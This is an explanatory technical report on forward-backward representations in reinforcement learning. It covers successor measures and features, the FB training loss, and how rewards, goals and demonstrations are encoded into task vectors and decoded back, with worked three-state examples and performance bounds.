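# Forward-Backward Representations in Reinforcement Learning: Can Their Embeddings Be Read as Goals?

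## Background: predicting future states instead of one reward

The forward-backward (FB) representation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the results of its actions. Most reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize one numerical signal, the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed FB as a way to train an agent without any reward and let the user supply one afterwards. The method now underlies behavioral foundation models, which are pretrained policies that a user can prompt with many tasks in one environment or body. For example, Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid, accepts motions, poses and rewards as prompts. Such a model converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that selects the agent's behaviour. Working out which goal a vector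 stands for requires knowing where its numbers come from. They are derived, in several steps, from counts of future states.

### Why a Q-function serves only one reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

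The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state that follows s. Q-functions let an agent compare actions. If the agent switches to the action with the highest Q-value in each state, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Under certain conditions, repeatedly evaluating the policy and switching in this way leads to an optimal policy.

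The usual notation writes the policy as a superscript on Q and leaves out the reward, but Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Horde* that Q depends on the reward just as much. A Q-value mixes where the policy will go with what the rewards are there, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A high Q-value might reflect one large reward nearby or a long run of small ones. If the reward changes in even one state, the Q-values of every state from which the agent might reach it change too, and the agent has to learn them again.

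An agent with a full model of the environment does not have this problem, since it can simulate the future and add up whatever reward it is now given, but this takes a lot of computation each time it makes a decision. In *Predictive representations*, a review of work in artificial intelligence and neuroscience, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) place the successor representation between these options. Like a Q-function, it stores predictions computed in advance, but many rewards can share them.

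### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, asked which other states an agent should generalize to when it learns that one state is valuable. He proposed that two states are similar to the extent that the same states follow them. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) illustrates this with a walled room adapted from his example. One spot is close to the agent in a straight line but behind a wall, and another is farther away with a clear path. The second spot is more similar to the agent's position in terms of the states that follow, even though the first is nearer by coordinates.

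The successor representation of a policy is a table M. The entry M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′, counting from the next time step onward, after the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Multiplying each count by the reward in that state and adding up gives the Q-function:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), or in matrix form Q = M r

All the dynamics sit in M and all the rewards in r. A new reward means a new r and the same M.

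Three states in a fixed cycle are enough to see it work. The agent moves from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 back to 0, with no choice of action, and γ is 0.5. Starting from state 0, it reaches state 1 at the next step, which counts 1, and again three steps later, which counts 0.5³ = 0.125, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.125) = 1.143. State 2 always comes one step later and so receives half of that, 0.571, and state 0 receives half again, 0.286. The full table is:

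| Starting state | Visits to state 0 | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 1.143 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 1.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 |

Each column of M is the value function for a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere. The value function for any other reward is a weighted sum of the columns, with the reward at each state as the weight. For a reward of 1 at state 2, the values are the last column: 0.571 from state 0, 1.143 from state 1, and 0.286 from state 2. If the reward changes to 3 at state 0 and −1 at state 2, the value from state 0 is 3 × 0.286 − 0.571 = 0.286, with no new learning.

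An agent can learn M without seeing a reward. Carvalho and colleagues give a rule with the same form as ordinary temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate one step later. After a move to s′, the entry for each target state should equal 1 if s′ is that target and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the entry that starts from s′. In the cycle, M(0, 2) should equal 0 + 0.5 × M(1, 2) = 0.5 × 1.143 ≈ 0.571. If the transition probabilities are known, the formula M = T(I − γT)⁻¹ gives the whole table directly, where T is the matrix of the policy's one-step transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix.

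M is limited because it belongs to one policy. Suppose the agent can also choose to stay in state 2. A policy that walks to state 2 and stays there has a different table. From state 0 it visits state 1 once, counting 1, and spends 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 at state 2, so the reward at state 2 is now worth 1 instead of 0.571. The old table is still somewhat useful for finding this policy. By the old table, staying once in state 2 and then resuming the cycle is worth 1.143, against 0.286 for moving on, so an agent that compares the actions will switch to staying. But if the reward later moves to state 0, the staying policy's table has a zero for that state, and the agent needs the cycle again. Different rewards call for different policies, each with its own M. Carvalho and colleagues list two more limits: the table needs a finite list of states, and it becomes wrong when the environment's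 dynamics change.

### Continuous spaces and the successor measure

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the probability of reaching one exact configuration is normally zero. The successor measure M(s, a, X) therefore gives the expected discounted time that the policy will spend in a set of states X, rather than in a single state. Its total over the whole space is always 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is somewhere at every step. In the cycle, each row of the table adds up to 2. The Q-function is still the reward weighted by M, but with an integral instead of a sum.

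A naive algorithm cannot learn such an object in a continuous space, because an agent rewarded only for hitting an exact target point will never receive the reward. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) shows that a different update avoids this problem. It credits each transition for the state it reached, which is itself one of the targets. Every step therefore provides information, and the estimates have finite variance even in continuous spaces.

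They also store M as a density relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the training data. The density m(s, a, s′) is the discounted time the policy spends near s′ relative to how common s′ is in the data. When m exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the policy visits s′ more often than s′ appears in the data. Q is the expected value of m times the reward, over states drawn from the data. FB approximates this density as a product of two learned vectors, the forward embedding F and the backward embedding B.

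This report uses the convention of *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023), in which counting starts at the next step and B takes only a state as input. Blier and colleagues instead count the current state as the first visit, which in the cycle would give state 0 the value 1.143 when the agent starts there. Touati and Ollivier do the same, and they define M and B over state-action pairs.

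### Cumulants and successor features

The arithmetic above also works for signals other than reward. *The Option Keyboard* (2021), following Sutton and Barto's textbook, uses the word cumulant for any signal on transitions that is summed over future time like a reward. A general value function is the expected sum of a cumulant under some policy. Sutton and colleagues defined it by four choices: the policy, the signal, a rule for when to stop counting, and a final value added on stopping. In a game whose real reward is for winning or losing, a signal of 1 per move and a final value of 0 give the expected number of moves left. The stopping rule need not match a real ending. For example, a racer's spouse could count past the end of the race until the racer comes home for dinner.

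General value functions are attractive for interpreting learned representations because each one is the exact answer to a specific question about the future, such as how often a robot's bump sensor will fire if the robot follows a wall. An estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to machines that wear out, with a definition that needs neither actions nor rewards. The successor representation is a set of general value functions, one per state, each with a cumulant of 1 on arrival in that state and 0 otherwise.

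A table with one entry per state is often larger than anyone needs. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a short list of cumulants. Take d state features φ(s), for example whether the agent holds a cup, or its speed. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of these features under a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, then the weights w are the same at every time step and come out of the sum, which leaves

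Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory with a stable production line and unstable prices. The features are quantities of goods and the weights w are their prices, so a price change requires only a new w. When each feature marks a single state, successor features reduce to the successor representation.

Requiring the reward to be linear in the features limits which rewards the method can represent. In the three-state cycle, suppose the only feature is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 0. Its successor feature is 1.714 from state 0 and 1.429 from state 1. A reward of 1 at state 2 alone is not a multiple of this feature, and the best fit, with equal weight on the three states, is w = 0.5. The resulting values are 0.857 from state 0 and 0.714 from state 1, while the true values are 0.571 and 1.143, so the fit ranks the two states in the wrong order. Barreto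 and colleagues call the linear form unrestrictive because one can always add the reward itself to the features. This is correct, but it is of little help to a designer who does not yet know the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that a method with fixed features needs one feature per goal state to represent goals, which means infinitely many features in a continuous space.

Carvalho and colleagues report that in most work people have designed the features by hand. Features can also be learned, for example by training a network to reconstruct the agent's observations, but such methods do not ensure that later rewards will be linear in the learned features.

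Successor features are still defined for one policy, and two methods extend them to many. Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of them. If the value estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library. The later universal successor features replace the library with a continuous family of policies. The network takes a vector z as input, and the policy for z picks the action that maximises ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz. So z both holds the weights of a reward and selects the policy meant to maximise that reward. For a new reward, linear regression on the features gives z. Touati and colleagues restate the guarantee that the selected policy is optimal if ψ is exact and the reward is linear in the features.

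### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Touati and colleagues define the general problem these methods address. During training, the algorithm sees only transitions, each a state, an action and a next state, and computes from them a compact representation of the environment. When a user later specifies a reward function, the algorithm must immediately return a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. They judge this policy against an ordinary agent trained on the same transitions with the rewards attached. They call the method truly zero-shot only when the user gives an explicit reward function, such as 1 at a known goal state and 0 elsewhere. If the user instead supplies a modest sample of states with their rewards, they call it few-shot with zero planning.

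Listing all possible rewards up to some precision and learning the best policy for each in advance would solve the problem, but no computer could finish the list. A workable method has to use what the tasks have in common. For example, an agent that can go from a to b and from b to c already has most of what it needs to go from a to c.

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, explain that zero-shot methods may not use fine-tuning or planning because both produce behaviour that the learned representation did not already contain. They found the remaining condition, no "substantial computation", too vague, and proposed as a strict reference point that the computation needed to find the policy should not grow with the number of behaviours stored. Searching a library of stored policies does not meet this condition, though many researchers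 accept it as zero-shot. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) uses the term more loosely still, counting learned world models with a planner as zero-shot methods, which the definition of Di Ventura and colleagues would exclude. Agents that learn to reach any goal state do not qualify either, because after training they cannot take on a reward spread over many states.

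### What it would mean to read the vector

Many of these methods encode what the user wants as a vector, and the agent acts according to that vector. The vector is easy to interpret in the successor representation of the three-state cycle, because it lists the reward for each state. Learned embeddings raise three questions that need separate answers.

*Can a user turn a known goal into a vector?* In the cycle, a goal at state 2 has the reward vector (0, 0, 1). With successor features, the regression always returns some vector, but that vector may represent the goal poorly, as the example with one feature showed. For FB, Touati and colleagues use B(s) as the vector for reaching a state s.

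In the cycle, an observer can turn an unknown vector back into a goal, since (3, 0, −1) can only mean a reward of 3 at state 0 and −1 at state 2. Successor features also allow this, because φ(s)ᵀz is a reward function for any z. The recovered goal may still be one of many, however. Di Ventura and colleagues note that different rewards can produce indistinguishable behaviour, which makes their vectors ambiguous. With the "stay" action available, for example, a reward of 1 at state 2 leads to the same policy as a reward of 5 there, or as a reward of 1 there and 0.1 at state 0.

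In Barreto and colleagues' factory example, the third component is the price of the third product because a person defined it that way. Features learned by a network have no predefined meaning. Two training runs that predict the future equally well may divide the same information among their components differently, so the same component may mean different things in each run.

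## How the two embeddings are trained and how a task becomes a vector

Since each reward may need its own policy, FB learns the successor measures of a whole family of policies at once. The policies differ only in their task vector z, a list of d numbers. The forward embedding F takes a state, an action and z as inputs, while the backward embedding B takes only a state, so all the policies share B.

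### The definition, and why it gives optimal policies

Touati and Ollivier define a forward-backward representation by two conditions that hold for every z:

M(s, a, ds′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(ds′), where M is the successor measure of the policy π_z

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz

In the equation for M, the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) is the density of that successor measure relative to the data. The equation for π_z defines the policy from F. F therefore has to describe the behaviour of a policy that F itself defines, so training has to search for an F and B that satisfy both equations at once.

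If the conditions hold, finding the best policy for a reward r takes one average. The argument has four steps.

1. The Q-function of any policy is the average, over states s′ drawn from the data, of its density times the reward. For π_z this gives Q(s, a) = E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) r(s′)].
2. F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the average: Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = E[r(s′)B(s′)].
3. Now run the policy whose task vector is z_r itself. Its Q-function for the reward r is F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r.
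4. By definition, this policy picks the action that maximises F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. It already takes the best action according to its own Q-function, so switching actions cannot improve it, and it is optimal for r.

The two conditions do not involve a reward, so training does not need one. In practice a network satisfies the conditions only approximately, and Touati and Ollivier prove that the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the error.

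The formula in the second step holds for any pairing of policy and reward, so F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r predicts how well the policy for one task would do on another. Touati and Ollivier suggest using this when z_r lies far from the vectors used in training, where F may be unreliable. The agent can then use the formula to compare several values of z like those used in training, and act on the best. Touati and Ollivier did not need to do this in their experiments.

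The three-state cycle with the extra "stay" action in state 2 has an exact solution with d = 3. Suppose the three states are equally common in the data. Let B(s) have a 1 in the position of state s and 0 elsewhere, and let F(s, a, z) be the row of expected visits under π_z, multiplied by 3 because each state makes up a third of the data. The task vector of a reward is then a third of the reward at each state. In state 2, where the agent has a choice, the numbers are:

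| Reward | z | F for moving on | F for staying | Value of moving on | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at state 2 | (0, 0, 1/3) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 6) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 at state 0 | (1/3, 0, 0) | (3.43, 1.71, 0.86) | (1.71, 0.86, 3.43) | 1.14 | 0.57 |

The values are the products of F and z. In the first row the agent stays where it is, and in the second it moves on. F differs between the rows for the same state and action because it describes what happens afterwards, when the two policies act differently.

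### The training loss

Training uses transitions (s, a, s₁), where s₁ is the state that followed. The one-step rule for the successor table carries over to sets of states as a Bellman equation:

M(s, a, X) = P(s₁ is in X) + γ E[M(s₁, π_z(s₁), X)]

Training replaces M with F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(ds′) and adjusts F and B to bring the two sides closer together.

Touati and colleagues measure the gap between the sides by dividing by ρ, squaring, and averaging over the data. This seems to require the density P/ρ of the next state, which nobody knows. Multiplying out the square removes the difficulty. One term is the product of FᵀB and P/ρ, averaged over ρ. There ρ cancels, and what remains is the average of FᵀB over next states that actually occurred. The square of P/ρ contains neither F nor B, so training can ignore it. The result is

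L = E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)ᵀB̄(s′))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₁)]

Here s′ is a state drawn from the data independently of the transition. F̄ and B̄ are target networks, copies of F and B whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the originals. As in other temporal-difference methods, they keep the training targets from changing as quickly as the networks being trained.

Minimising the squared term alone would set the predicted density of s′ to γ times the density predicted one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the state that came next. In the cycle without the stay action, the two terms together give the correct density. From state 0 the agent always moves to state 1. Write x for the predicted density of state 1. The target network's density for state 1, starting from state 1, is 3 × 0.286 = 0.857, and state 1 makes up a third of the data, so the part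 of the loss that contains x is ⅓(x − 0.5 × 0.857)² − 2x. It is smallest at x = 3 + 0.429 = 3.43, which is 3 times the 1.143 visits in the table of the cycle. The 3 is the unknown P/ρ, and the minimisation produced it without any estimate of ρ. State 2 does not come next, so only the squared term matters. The target network's density for state 2, starting from state 1, is 3.43, so the term is smallest at 0.5 × 3.43 = 1.71, which is also correct.

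Touati and Ollivier point out that with this form the true error is not observable, so one cannot judge from the loss how close F and B are to a solution. They also warn that in a large environment most pairs of a transition and an independent state are unrelated, which could make the updates noisy, though they did not run into this problem.

### The other parts of the algorithm

**Sampling task vectors.** The conditions must hold for every z, so each training step draws new values of z. Touati and Ollivier took the direction of z from a Gaussian and chose its length at random. Touati and colleagues drew half of the vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √d and set the other half to B(s), the vector for reaching state s, for random states s in the data. One transition can train any number of policies, because the environment's response to action a does not depend on z. The action π_z would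 take next does depend on z, but the policy network supplies it.

**Keeping B orthonormal.** The main loss fixes only the product of F and B, so doubling B and halving F leaves it unchanged. An extra loss pushes the matrix C = E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ] towards the identity, where each component of B has an average square of 1 and different components are uncorrelated over the data. The embeddings can then no longer be stretched, but they can still be rotated, which matters for interpreting them. Like the main loss, the extra loss can be computed from pairs of states in the data alone. Up to a constant, it is the average of (B(s)ᵀB(s′))² − |B(s)|² − |B(s′)|².

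**An auxiliary loss for the values that the policy uses.** The policy depends on F(s, a, z) only through its product with z, whereas the main loss trains the product of F(s, a, z) with every other vector too. Touati and colleagues added a loss for the one product that matters. They multiply both sides of the Bellman equation by B(s′)ᵀC⁻¹z and integrate over s′. The left side becomes F(s, a, z)ᵀz, because the integral of B(s′)B(s′)ᵀ over the data is C and cancels C⁻¹. The loss is then

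L′ = E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀz − B(s₁)ᵀC⁻¹z − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)ᵀz)²]

This has the form of an ordinary Q-learning loss with reward B(s₁)ᵀC⁻¹z. Any solution of the main loss also solves this one, so its only effect is to concentrate accuracy where it matters for the policy. Touati and colleagues call the resulting differences modest.

**The actor network.** When there are only a few actions, the agent can compute F(s, a, z)ᵀz for each and choose the action with the largest value. Touati and Ollivier used a softened version of this choice during training to avoid instability. A robot with continuous joint commands has infinitely many actions, so Touati and colleagues trained a separate policy network π(s, z) to output an action with a high value of F(s, a, z)ᵀz. They also adopted two precautions from TD3, an algorithm for continuous control. They trained two forward networks and used the smaller prediction,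 and they added a little noise to the actions.

In pseudocode, one training step looks like this, with a single forward network for brevity:

```
draw a batch of transitions (s_i, a_i, s1_i) from the data
draw z_i: half from the sphere of radius √d, half as B(s) for random s

next_i = π(s1_i, z_i) + noise
M_ij   = F(s_i, a_i, z_i) · B(s1_j)
T_ij   = γ F̄(s1_i, next_i, z_i) · B̄(s1_j)
main   = ½ mean over i≠j of (M_ij − T_ij)²  −  mean over i of M_ii

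ortho  = mean over i≠j of (B(s1_i) · B(s1_j))²  −  2 mean of |B(s1_i)|²

C      = mean of B(s1_i) B(s1_i)ᵀ
r_i    = B(s1_i) · C⁻¹ z_i                          (held fixed)
aux    = mean of (F(s_i, a_i, z_i)·z_i − r_i − γ F̄(s1_i, next_i, z_i)·z_i)²

change F and B to reduce main + ortho + aux / d
change π to increase F(s_i, π(s_i, z_i), z_i) · z_i
move F̄ and B̄ slightly towards F and B
```

The next states of the other transitions in the batch serve as the independent states s′, so a batch of 1,024 transitions supplies about a million pairs. Touati and colleagues ran a million such steps, with d = 50 for simulated walking robots and d = 100 for a maze. Their B is a small network whose output always has length √d. Their F is much larger, and training became unstable when they fed the state, action and z into it directly instead of first processing the state with the action and, separately,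 the state with z.

If a designer knows that future rewards will depend only on part of the state, such as the agent's position, B can take that part alone as input while F still takes the whole state. For the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images and B only the two coordinates of the character. The model then has to predict only where the character will be, and it can still represent any reward that is a function of the character's position. It cannot represent rewards that depend on anything else, such as where the monsters are. This choice also partly settles how to interpret z before training, since every task vector in such a model concerns only the character's position.

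### Turning a task into a vector

Every way of specifying a task is a special case of z = E[r(s)B(s)], with the average taken over the training data.

| What the user supplies | Task vector |
|---|---|
| A reward function r | average of r(s)B(s) over stored training states |
| Samples of states with rewards r₁, …, r_n | average of r_i B(s_i) |
| A goal state g | B(g) |
| A goal g and states x₁, …, x_k to avoid | B(g) − λ(B(x₁) + … + B(x_k)) |
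| A demonstration with states s₁, …, s_n | average of B(s_i) |

**Rewards.** If the reward function is known, the user evaluates it on stored states and averages the product of reward and backward embedding. If the reward is available only as measurements, the samples have to come from the same distribution as the training data. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 reward samples per task. In the cycle, suppose the reward is 3 at state 0 and 1 at state 2. The correct vector is (1, 0, 1/3), and the best policy is to keep going around the cycle. If 80% of the samples come from state 2 and 10% from each of the other states, the plain average is (0.3, 0, 0.8). That vector corresponds to a reward of 0.9 at state 0 and 2.4 at state 2, for which the best policy is to stay in state 2.

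Touati and Ollivier correct the plain average by multiplying it by the inverse of E[BBᵀ] over the samples, and then by C. In the example, this divides each component by the share of samples from that state and multiplies it by a third, which restores (1, 0, 1/3). This is equivalent to fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the components of B, then averaging the fitted reward times B over the training distribution. The correction is exact when the reward is such a sum, and the user needs to keep only the d × d matrix C instead of the training data.

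Too few samples cause a different error. If F and B were perfect, a vector from n samples would yield the optimal policy for a reward that is nonzero only at those n states. A small d reduces this error because B cannot represent such a sharply peaked reward. Touati and Ollivier recommend training a separate reward model and averaging its predictions over the stored states when the environment model is good but reward samples are few.

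If the reward is positive at a single state g and zero elsewhere, the average reduces to B(g) times a positive number. That number can be dropped, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. The value of an action then becomes F(s, a, B(g))ᵀB(g), the density of time that the policy will spend at g, so the agent tries to reach g early and stay there. Because the scale of the reward does not affect the best policy, implementations also rescale z to a standard length before using it, which discards the information about whether a reward was 1 or 5.

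**Goals with conditions.** Task vectors can be added because the average is linear in the reward. Subtracting λB(x) from B(g) penalizes state x, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. λ also has to correct for how common x and g are in the data, which the user does not normally know. Similarly, B(g₁) + B(g₂) rewards the agent for reaching either of two goals. Because B(g) stands for a reward of 1/ρ(g) at g, the two rewards are equal only if both goals are equally common in the data, and otherwise the rarer goal has the larger reward.

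Adding the vectors for two goals does not add their policies or Q-functions. The agent with the vector B(g₁) + B(g₂) should head for the nearer goal, and no weighted sum of the two single-goal Q-functions describes that behaviour. FB can represent it because F takes the summed vector as an input and may return something very different from what it returns for either goal alone. An agent trained only to reach single goals does not take a summed vector as input.

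**Demonstrations.** Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) present Meta Motivo in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. It turns a recorded motion into a vector by averaging B over the motion's states. They take the formula from earlier work by Pirotta and colleagues and call it ER_FB, for "empirical reward via FB". It needs no record of the actions, so it works with motion capture of a person. The name fits because the average equals the general form E[r(s)B(s)] for the reward r(s) = ρ_τ(s)/ρ(s), where ρ_τ is the distribution of states in the demonstration. This reward is high in states that are common in the demonstration and rare in the training data.

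This reward ignores the order of the states. If the demonstration consists of several full rounds of the three-state cycle, its vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which represents a reward of 1 in every state. Staying in state 2 forever then earns as much as going round the cycle, so the reward doesn't favour the demonstrated behaviour. The example is extreme, because in a large environment a demonstration visits only a small part of the state space, and the reward at least keeps the agent there. Including velocities in the states also preserves some of the order, since a leg swinging forward and a leg swinging back are then different states. But an agent can still match the demonstrated states without repeating the motion.

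Tirinzoni and colleagues chose the formula because it is simple and works well in practice. They also use it during training, where task vectors come from goal states, random vectors, and ER_FB of recorded motions. An additional network rewards policies for resembling those motions. This approach treats each recording as something that one of the FB policies could have produced. The researchers acknowledge that the recordings contain noise and artifacts and generally do not come from a single purposeful policy.

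### Decoding a vector into a reward

The auxiliary loss already contains the formula for the opposite direction. It trains F(s, a, z)ᵀz as the Q-function of the reward

r_z(s) = B(s)ᵀC⁻¹z

which is the decoded reward of z. Encoding this reward confirms that it belongs to z: E[r_z(s)B(s)] = E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ]C⁻¹z = CC⁻¹z = z. By the argument for optimality, if F and B satisfy the two conditions, π_z is an optimal policy for r_z. The formula works for any vector, including a random one or one from a demonstration, as long as C has an inverse. With the orthonormality loss C is close to the identity, and the decoded reward is approximately B(s)ᵀz.

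Decoding a vector into a reward and encoding it again therefore returns the same vector, but encoding a reward and then decoding it may not return the same reward. For example, if B in the cycle has a single component, equal to 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 0, a reward of 1 at state 2 gives z = 1/3. C is 2/3, so the decoded reward is 0.5 in both state 1 and state 2. Linear regression on the same feature gave the same fit in the background section. The two always agree because C⁻¹E[rB] is the formula for the regression weights of r on the components of B. Decoding recovers the part of the reward that B can express. As Touati and Ollivier put it, any reward uncorrelated with B counts as 0.

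For goals, the decoded reward is therefore usually spread over a neighbourhood of states instead of concentrated at the goal. In the networks of Touati and colleagues, where every B(s) has length √d, the vector B(g) decodes to a reward of roughly B(s)ᵀB(g). This reward has its maximum, d, at the goal and is nearly as high at states whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Prompting the model with one exact state therefore also rewards reaching its neighbours, as determined by B.

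Decoding uses only B and C, so errors in F do not affect it. The decoded reward is the one the algorithm trained π_z to maximise, but how closely the behaviour of π_z follows that reward depends on F, the actor network and whether the data contained the necessary actions.

The same vector can also be read as a prediction of behaviour. For a given starting state and action, F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) predicts how much time the policy will spend near each state s′. A researcher can plot these predictions over many states and compare the map with what the agent does when it runs. Touati and colleagues stress that an agent trained only to reach goals lacks this information, because it learns only the value of trying to reach each goal g. FB also learns how much a policy aimed at g visits every other state g′. The map inherits all the errors of F, so a wrong map may mean either that the vector was misread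 or that the model was badly trained.

### The components of B as learned cumulants

The equation for M also shows what the individual components of F predict. Take the features φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s). Their successor features under π_z are the integral of φ(s′) against the successor measure, which gives

ψ(s, a, z) = E[C⁻¹B(s′)B(s′)ᵀ] F(s, a, z) = C⁻¹C F(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)

with s′ drawn from the data. F is therefore the vector of successor features of C⁻¹B. Each component of C⁻¹B is a cumulant, and the matching component of F is the expected discounted sum of that cumulant under π_z. When B is exactly orthonormal, the cumulants are the components of B themselves. The task vectors match too. Regressing a reward on the features C⁻¹B gives the weights E[r(s)B(s)], which is the FB formula for z.

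Once training is complete, FB thus behaves like universal successor features with a particular choice of features. Successor features require φ to be supplied from outside, and the condition that ψ sums up φ does not ensure that φ is any good, since setting both to zero satisfies it perfectly. In FB, F = B = 0 fails because a successor measure has a total of 1/(1 − γ), which a product of zeros cannot match. FB instead learns the features that best reproduce the successor measures of its policies. Touati and colleagues therefore describe the relation as one-directional: a solution for FB always provides successor features, but the converse does not hold in general.

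Touati and Ollivier also prove the reverse identity, which explains the name of the backward embedding. At an optimum of the loss for a single policy, B(s′) is, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix, a sum of F over starting states, each weighted by how much time the policy spends at s′ after starting there. States that the agent reaches from the same places therefore get similar B, just as states that lead to the same places get similar F. The full algorithm uses one B for all the policies, so B is a compromise among the embeddings that would fit each policy.

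Every component of F is therefore a prediction with an exact meaning, but nobody chose the signal it predicts. That signal is the corresponding component of B, which is whatever function of the state helped FᵀB fit the data. A researcher can compute it for any state and look for a pattern, but the training loss doesn't require the pattern to correspond to speed, posture or any other named quantity.

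## What the mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B satisfy their two conditions exactly, then for every bounded reward r, the policy for z_r = E[r(s)B(s)] is optimal and F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r is the optimal Q-function. The theorem requires data that contain every state the policies can reach, because the density that F and B represent does not exist for states absent from the data.

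Real networks satisfy the conditions only approximately, and they have far fewer components than an exact solution needs. Either shortcoming can lower the agent's reward.

### From prediction errors to lost reward

For each starting state and action, take the gap between F(s, a, z_r)ᵀB(s′) and the true density, and average it over states s′ from the data. Let ε be the largest of these averages. Touati and Ollivier prove that from any state the policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

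3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute value of the reward. The bound follows in three steps.

1. The true Q-function of π_z is the average of the true density times r, and the estimate F(s, a, z)ᵀz is the average of the predicted density times r. They differ by at most ε‖r‖.
2. An optimal Q-function equals the expected next reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. The policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so an exact estimate would satisfy this equation. The actual estimate misses it by at most 2ε‖r‖. Errors of this size at every step, discounted, add up to at most 2ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) between the estimate and the optimal Q-function.
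3. Adding the error from step 1 gives at most 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) between the policy's true value and the optimal value.

The bound shows that the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the error, but it is of little use as a numerical estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound gives no guarantee once ε reaches 1/3. With γ = 0.98, the density averages 50 over the data, so an ε of 1/3 is less than 1% of that average.

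In a continuous environment, the density may not exist as an ordinary function, for example when each action leads to exactly one next state. In that case, Touati and Ollivier compare the successor measures themselves, and ‖r‖ becomes the larger of the reward's greatest value and its greatest steepness. This version covers rewards that change gradually between neighbouring states, but not a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed distance from a goal.

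Touati and Ollivier also derive a sharper formula in which only errors within one step of the optimal path matter. Along that path, F has to rank the right action above the alternatives. The future reward and its optimal path are unknown during training, so the loss has to reduce errors everywhere.

Estimating z from N measured rewards adds a further error. The bound on the resulting loss shrinks like √(d/N), so halving the bound takes four times as many samples. The proof is not straightforward, because a small change in z can change F completely. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.99, and a slightly different reward raises the second to 1.01. The achievable value hardly changes, but the agent now takes the second action and goes somewhere else. Two nearly identical task vectors can therefore produce very different behaviour, although the two policies perform almost equally well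 on either reward.

### How many components an exact solution needs

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists for any environment with finitely many states and actions if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. In their paper, B takes a state and an action. When B takes only a state, as it does here, d need only be at least the number of states. The exact solution for the three-state cycle had one component of B per state.

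Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that one component per state-action pair is also necessary. They count visits from the current state-action pair onward and multiply M by 1 − γ so that its total is 1. As a matrix with one row and one column per state-action pair, M is then (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the policy's transition probabilities. This matrix has an inverse, so its rank, the number of independent rows, equals the number of state-action pairs. A product of F and B with d components has a rank of at most d, so it can equal M only if d is at least the number of pairs.

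By the same argument, the rank is at most the number of states when visits are counted from the next step and B is a function of the state. In the three-state cycle the rank is 3, so no pair of two-component embeddings can reproduce the table of visits.

Zheng and colleagues list further necessary conditions. The rank of B must equal the number of state-action pairs, and F, taken over all task vectors together, must have at least that rank. The same B must also fit every policy, so solving for B from the F and successor measure of each z's policy must give the same answer. They note that the rank conditions alone do not ensure that a solution exists.

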